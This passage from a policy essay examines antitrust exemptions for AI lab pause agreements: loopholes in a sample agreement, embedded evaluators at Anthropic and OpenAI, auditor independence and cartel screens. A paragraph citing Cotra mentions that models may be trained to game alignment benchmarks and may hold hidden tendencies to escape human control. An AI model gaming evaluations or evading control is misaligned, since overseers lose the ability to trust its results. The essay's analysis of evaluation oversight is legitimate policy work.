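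In another case, US labs jointly limit access to new models so that Chinese developers have less chance to copy them. A single lab could not achieve this alone, because developers might only need to copy one of several similar models. But the agreement would also protect the labs from some of their cheapest competitors and make ordinary customers wait longer for new models. If such an agreement is necessary, someone other than the labs should have to approve it.

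The case for protecting information sharing is therefore fairly good, and new guidelines could provide some of that protection quickly. Guidelines could not stop customers or states from suing, so an exemption limited to information sharing would be a reasonable next step. The evidence does not yet justify letting labs agree to a slowdown just by giving secret notice.

### Whether a narrow exemption would stay narrow

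Critics also worry that an exemption for safety talks would gradually grow to cover much more. The history of the 2026 bill gives them some support. Felstead quotes a Law Reform Institute draft from May 2025 that protected only the exchange of information and assistance. By June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Latta, also covered exchanging information to coordinate a delay. The July bill also protected agreements to delay.

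Oversight weakened between June and July. Latta's amendment required notice to both the Attorney General and the FTC, and it removed the protection if either found that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill requires notice only to the Justice Department and drops that condition. If labs proved that safety was their only purpose, the Attorney General could not stop their agreement just because it harmed competition more than necessary.

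Some changes narrowed the exemption. The June text covered threats to critical infrastructure that would damage "national economic security". The July bill dropped that phrase, which could describe almost anything. It also requires a "substantial" risk of harm from self-improving AI, where the June text required only a "reasonable" one.

Antitrust exemptions can last for decades or be hard to renew. In 1945 Congress suspended most antitrust law for insurers until 1948 to give states time to regulate them. After that, the exemption continued wherever states regulated insurers, and health insurers kept it until 2021. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a long-term renewal of the cybersecurity exemption stalled, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

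A fixed expiry date would prevent an AI exemption from continuing without review by Congress, but a dispute about something else could then block renewal and end useful protection. Congress could reduce both risks by covering information sharing and agreed slowing in separate laws. The information-sharing law could last for years, while the law on agreed slowing could expire after, say, 12 months unless Congress renewed it.

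### When officials favour the companies

Requiring government approval helps only if officials are willing to refuse it. Recent federal work on frontier AI is not reassuring. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the framework it had developed for the most powerful models. A presidential order allowed officials to classify the tests used to determine which models are covered, and gave the final decision to the director of the National Security Agency. According to Fortune's source, only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the framework.

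Officials may have good security reasons to keep some tests secret. But if a threshold is secret, challengers can't object that it favours incumbents, and small labs have little influence over meetings they don't attend.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and the experts worried mainly about missing, weak or lopsided regulation. An exemption could contribute to that if Congress treated the labs' private agreement as a substitute for a law.

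Simple rules give officials fewer chances to favour particular labs. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a system that would reward labs for lowering the risk of their models, for example by choosing safer but much less efficient algorithms. Such a system could work very well, but it would depend on subjective judgements of risk, which makes it more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence. A fixed 60-day wait would leave less to officials' judgement, though it would delay a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one.

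Another check is to let customers and challengers keep their right to sue. If officials approved a slowdown because they favoured the incumbents, a challenger could still take its evidence to a judge. The labs would want some protection from such suits, or they might never sign. The Defense Production Act gives them some, but outsiders can at least learn of the agreement from the Attorney General's published finding. The July bill would also let outsiders sue, but it would keep secret the notice that could alert them to grounds for a suit.

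## Agreement terms and monitoring that would make abuse harder

Labs could abuse a badly worded pause agreement without breaking it, even if officials supervised it fairly. Suppose four invented labs, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, have computing power of 40, 30, 20 and 10 units and sign this draft:

1. From 1 January to 30 June, no member will start training a new frontier model.
2. From 1 July, no member will increase its computing power by more than 10 percent a year, counting from what it had on 1 January.
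3. A committee of members will interpret the agreement, decide who may join, and extend the pause if safety requires it.

The draft leaves prices alone, and six months is not very long. A lab could still profit from every clause.

### What the draft would let the labs do

Suppose Alder finished training its newest model on 20 December, and Cedar planned to start training a better one on 10 January. A pause until 30 June would make Cedar wait until July, so Alder would sell the best model for almost six months longer. Alder could get this advantage by suggesting a convenient date, without lying about any danger. The pause would also last until 30 June even if every lab had made its models safe by February.

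The growth limit would freeze the four labs' shares of computing power, and it would be even worse for newcomers. If a fifth lab, Elm, opened in March and then joined, its limit would be zero, because the 10 percent growth is calculated from the computing power a lab had on 1 January. Alder could also raise its first-year limit from 44 units to 66 by renting 20 extra units for 1 January and returning them the next day.

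The committee could do the most damage. It could leave Elm's application unanswered for months while cautious banks bought only from members, or extend the pause just before Cedar's training run. At every meeting, its members would also learn what their rivals planned to train and when, which would help them stop competing on other things.

A better draft might read:

1. A pause starts when a model fails a published test for a dangerous capability and a second evaluator confirms the result. A developer whose own models pass the test may carry on.
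2. The pause ends after 90 days unless an independent panel renews it.
3. Between pauses, every developer may use up to 40 units of computing power for training, whatever it used before. The ceiling changes only by a formula that members agree in advance.
4. A developer with annual revenue below $500 million takes a short, free test and owes nothing more unless a model fails it.
5. Any developer may join on the same terms within 30 days of applying. Members may not punish developers that stay out.
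6. An independent auditor runs the tests and keeps each member's data from the others. Members do not discuss prices, customers or hiring.
7. The auditor publishes the reasons for starting, renewing and ending each pause.

### What the better terms would cost

If test results triggered the pause, Alder could no longer choose a convenient date, but tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the labs together test 20 safe models a year, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing. The chance of at least one false alarm a year is then 64 percent. Requiring a second, independent failure cuts that to about 5 percent, but if each test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, only 81 percent will fail both. As a reasonable compromise, a lab could stop at once when its model fails the first test, and the others could stop only if that model also fails the second.

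Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, the other labs stop work on "similar" models without first having a chance to show that their own are safe. Giving them that chance would protect Cedar better. Cedar can't test a model it hasn't trained, but it could test the model at stages during training.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Labs report results on alignment benchmarks, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. A trigger based on test results is therefore more trustworthy for a capability evaluators can demonstrate, such as breaking into a computer network, than for a hidden tendency to escape control. If loss of control is the main fear, the agreement may need a trigger that relies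 more on judgement, which would be easier to abuse.

The 90-day limit means that anyone who wants a longer pause has to justify it. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) similarly recommends expiry dates for AI laws, so that legislators have to check whether a law is working. But a danger may last longer than 90 days, and the panel might be too timid about renewing the pause or renew it out of habit. Labs could also spend the pause collecting chips and data, then all start very large training runs on day 91, though the ceiling would limit that rush.

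The common ceiling would let Alder's rivals catch up, but it would weaken over time. If new methods double the efficiency of training each year, then two years from now 40 units will do what takes 160 today. The ceiling therefore has to fall, but a committee that could lower it at will might cut it to 30 just before a challenger planned to use 35. Fixing the reductions by formula prevents that, though a formula written today could be badly wrong within a year.

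Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company with $5 million in sales could download an open-weight model, train it to break into computers and stay far below the threshold. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on technology law, describes a common failure of this kind, in which a rule relies on a stand-in for what lawmakers care about and the stand-in stops working. In the better draft, revenue decides only how much testing a developer owes at first, and any developer that fails a test is covered, whatever its size. But a short test will miss some dangerous models, and the auditor would have to find small developers before it could test them. Frazier notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds in state laws spare them the burden of complying.

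Open membership would protect Elm from a committee that didn't want it. It could also make a cartel more complete, since the members of a slowdown profit most when every competitor joins. The better draft therefore protects developers that stay out. That protection also lets a reckless developer stay out, and only a law could stop it.

The ban on discussing hiring is needed because labs could easily claim that a pause requires stable safety teams, promise not to recruit one another's researchers, and save a lot of money on salaries. In 2010 the Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Google and Apple, over promises not to cold-call certain competitors' employees with job offers.

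Such a ban is hard to keep because safety and business information overlap. If Birch warns the others about a flaw in an unreleased model, it also tells them that the model exists. Birch could send the warning through the auditor, who would remove the name and the release date, but that takes time. For emergencies, the agreement could let researchers talk directly and file a record with the auditor the next day.

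### The evaluators already inside the labs

The better draft of the agreement depends heavily on its auditor. Nobody yet audits a pause across several rival labs, but evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and their arrangements show what access a lab will give outsiders and on what conditions.

In October, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that METR published the next month. For that assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power and headcount.

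That kind of access can reveal what public reports leave out. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. If an agreement had set its trigger at 2, the public would not have known how close Anthropic was to reaching it.

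OpenAI gave its evaluators less access under the agreements it announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

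These limits would matter even more to an auditor looking for collusion, because the evidence would probably be in executives' messages. A lab could open every model to inspection without revealing those messages. The evaluators' published assignments cover topics such as alignment, monitoring and the speed of research, but not collusion. A pause agreement would therefore need a second monitor with antitrust expertise and access to the records of anyone who talks to a rival.

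Limited access can also make a test inconclusive, so the agreement needs to say whether an inconclusive result triggers a pause. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. If the better draft counted an inconclusive test as a pass, labs would gain by obstructing the auditor. If it counted one as a failure that stopped everyone, Alder could halt its rivals by obstructing its own test. An inconclusive result should therefore stop only the lab that caused it.

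### Who the auditor depends on

Anthropic states in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for its November assessment, though Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic also provided equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI either, but OpenAI pays for the computing, must approve each team member, and decides on requests for more access.

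Refusing payment answers part of Karpf's worry about who pays the evaluators, but the lab still controls access, and an evaluator without access has no work to publish. Friendships can matter as well. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges observes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have a conflict of interest. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them.

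An evaluator that might one day sell itself to a lab also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it doesn't remove the incentive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include rules on disclosing conflicts and on cool-off periods.

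Under a pause agreement, member labs could pay a levy, scaled to revenue, into a fund that an outside body controls. That body would appoint the auditor for, say, three years, and no lab could dismiss the auditor or withdraw its access during that time. The labs might find this harder to accept than the pause itself.

Rivals can also coordinate through a shared auditor. If the auditor tells one developer that a rival won't resume training until May, that developer knows it can relax until then. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it already has to keep competitors' secrets from one another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename.

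Those habits would suit a mutual auditor, but someone has to compare the labs, so a few people would see every lab's information. Even if the auditor told members only whether they must stop, each member in a group of four could often guess whose model had failed.

Outsiders would also want the auditor's data. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information and considers both incidents near-misses. An auditor that held the secrets of every leading lab would be a more attractive target, so it should inspect as much of the data as possible on the labs' own machines and take away only its conclusions.

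### Redactions and published reasons

Anthropic could redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but could not veto it. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that it had relied on evidence they could not see.

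Antitrust law gives labs a good reason to redact, because competing labs should not see each other's computing plans. But the same redactions could hide evidence of abuse, and a reader can't tell which has been removed. The solution is to let a non-competitor read the full text. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For a pause agreement, an antitrust agency would be a better reader, since that committee belongs to one of the parties.

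Apollo negotiated some useful protections. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

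Under its terms, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The same restriction would defeat a pause agreement, because the models that labs hold back during a pause are internal by definition, and the public could not find out why it was waiting for them.

Publishing the reasons for a pause can be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen might help somebody repeat it. The auditor could instead publish which kind of test the model failed, by how much, who confirmed the result and what would end the pause, and send the method only to officials. The public would then have to trust officials about the most frightening cases, which are also the ones labs could most easily exaggerate.

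Lawyers will also object to publication. Stan notes that the subscribers built their complaint from the companies' own public statements, so a cautious lawyer would advise a lab to explain as little as possible. If the auditor gives the reasons instead, no lab has to announce that it is slowing down in response to a competitor.

### Signs of abuse in the data

Economists have developed screens, which are statistical checks for signs of collusion in prices and sales. In *Detecting Cartels* (2008), Joseph Harrington separates screening from the later work of ruling out innocent explanations and building a legal case. The signs he lists include prices that vary unusually little and market shares that barely change.

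Rosa Abrantes-Metz, Luke Froeb and two colleagues tested the idea about prices in *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006). They studied bids to supply the US military with frozen perch before and after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. After the collapse, the average price fell by 16 percent, while the standard deviation of prices, a measure of how much they varied, rose by more than 200 percent. They then searched for groups of petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, with unusually steady prices and found none.

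Four kinds of data would be worth watching during an AI pause:

- **Market shares.** Labs have been winning customers from one another quickly, so a year in which no lab's share moved by more than a point would be unusual. The trouble is that new models are what moves customers, so an honest pause would steady shares too.
- **Prices and costs.** Suppose a task costs a lab $4 to run and sells for $5. A year later it costs $3 and sells for $6, so the lab's margin has tripled. Rapidly growing demand could explain that if every chip is busy. It would be much harder to explain if the labs had chips standing idle.
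- **Slowing that the trigger doesn't require.** If a model fails a test on biological weapons and all four labs also postpone their new voice assistants, safety is a poor explanation. The same is true if the ceiling is 40 units and every lab that could reach it stops at 25.
- **Applications to join.** The auditor should record how long each applicant waited and how it scored. If established labs wait 20 days for a test and challengers with similar scores wait 70, the agreement is shutting challengers out, perhaps without anyone intending it.

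Unnecessary slowing is probably the most revealing of these signs, because an honest pause would not produce it. A single lab might be more cautious than the rules require, but it would be suspicious if four labs were all equally cautious about the same harmless product. Data on membership applications would be useful but scarce, since only a handful of developers would ever apply.

Screens raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the labs are abusing the agreement, and a screen flags 90 percent of abusive agreements and 10 percent of honest ones. After a flag, the chance of abuse is only 50 percent. A second flag from an equally accurate screen would raise it to 90 percent if the two screens' errors were independent. In practice the errors would often be related, because an honest pause can steady market shares and prices at the same time.

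Statistical screens also miss some manipulation. In *Libor manipulation?* (2012), Abrantes-Metz and colleagues studied a benchmark interest rate that banks helped set by reporting their own borrowing costs. They found some odd figures from individual banks, but judged the evidence inconsistent with a material manipulation of the rate. Barclays and several other banks later admitted submitting false figures.

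AI also lacks a good comparison market. The perch study compared bids from before and after the conspiracy ended, and the petrol study compared stations with one another. A pause that covered every frontier developer would leave no unaffected frontier market for comparison. The months before the pause would also be a poor baseline, because the labs would have been racing then, and screens would detect a sudden change when even an honest pause began.

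Open-weight models from developers outside the agreement would provide a partial comparison. If members' prices rose relative to those of open models of similar quality, investigators would have a reason to look closer. But the outside developers could also raise their prices once the leading labs stopped improving their models, and the gap would then look normal. Products that the pause doesn't restrict would provide another partial comparison, since labs should compete over them as hard as before.

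Antitrust agencies could start collecting monthly data on prices, discounts, market shares and release dates now, before any binding pause exists. They need data on discounts because labs' list prices seldom change, so a screen for steady list prices would flag labs even in a competitive market. The agencies should keep the screen's cut-offs secret, or a cartel could vary its prices just enough to avoid being flagged.

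If a price screen flags possible collusion, the flag should start an investigation, and the pause should stay in force until someone has checked the evidence. Otherwise a lab that wanted to end the pause could raise its own prices to trigger the screen, then resume the paused work.
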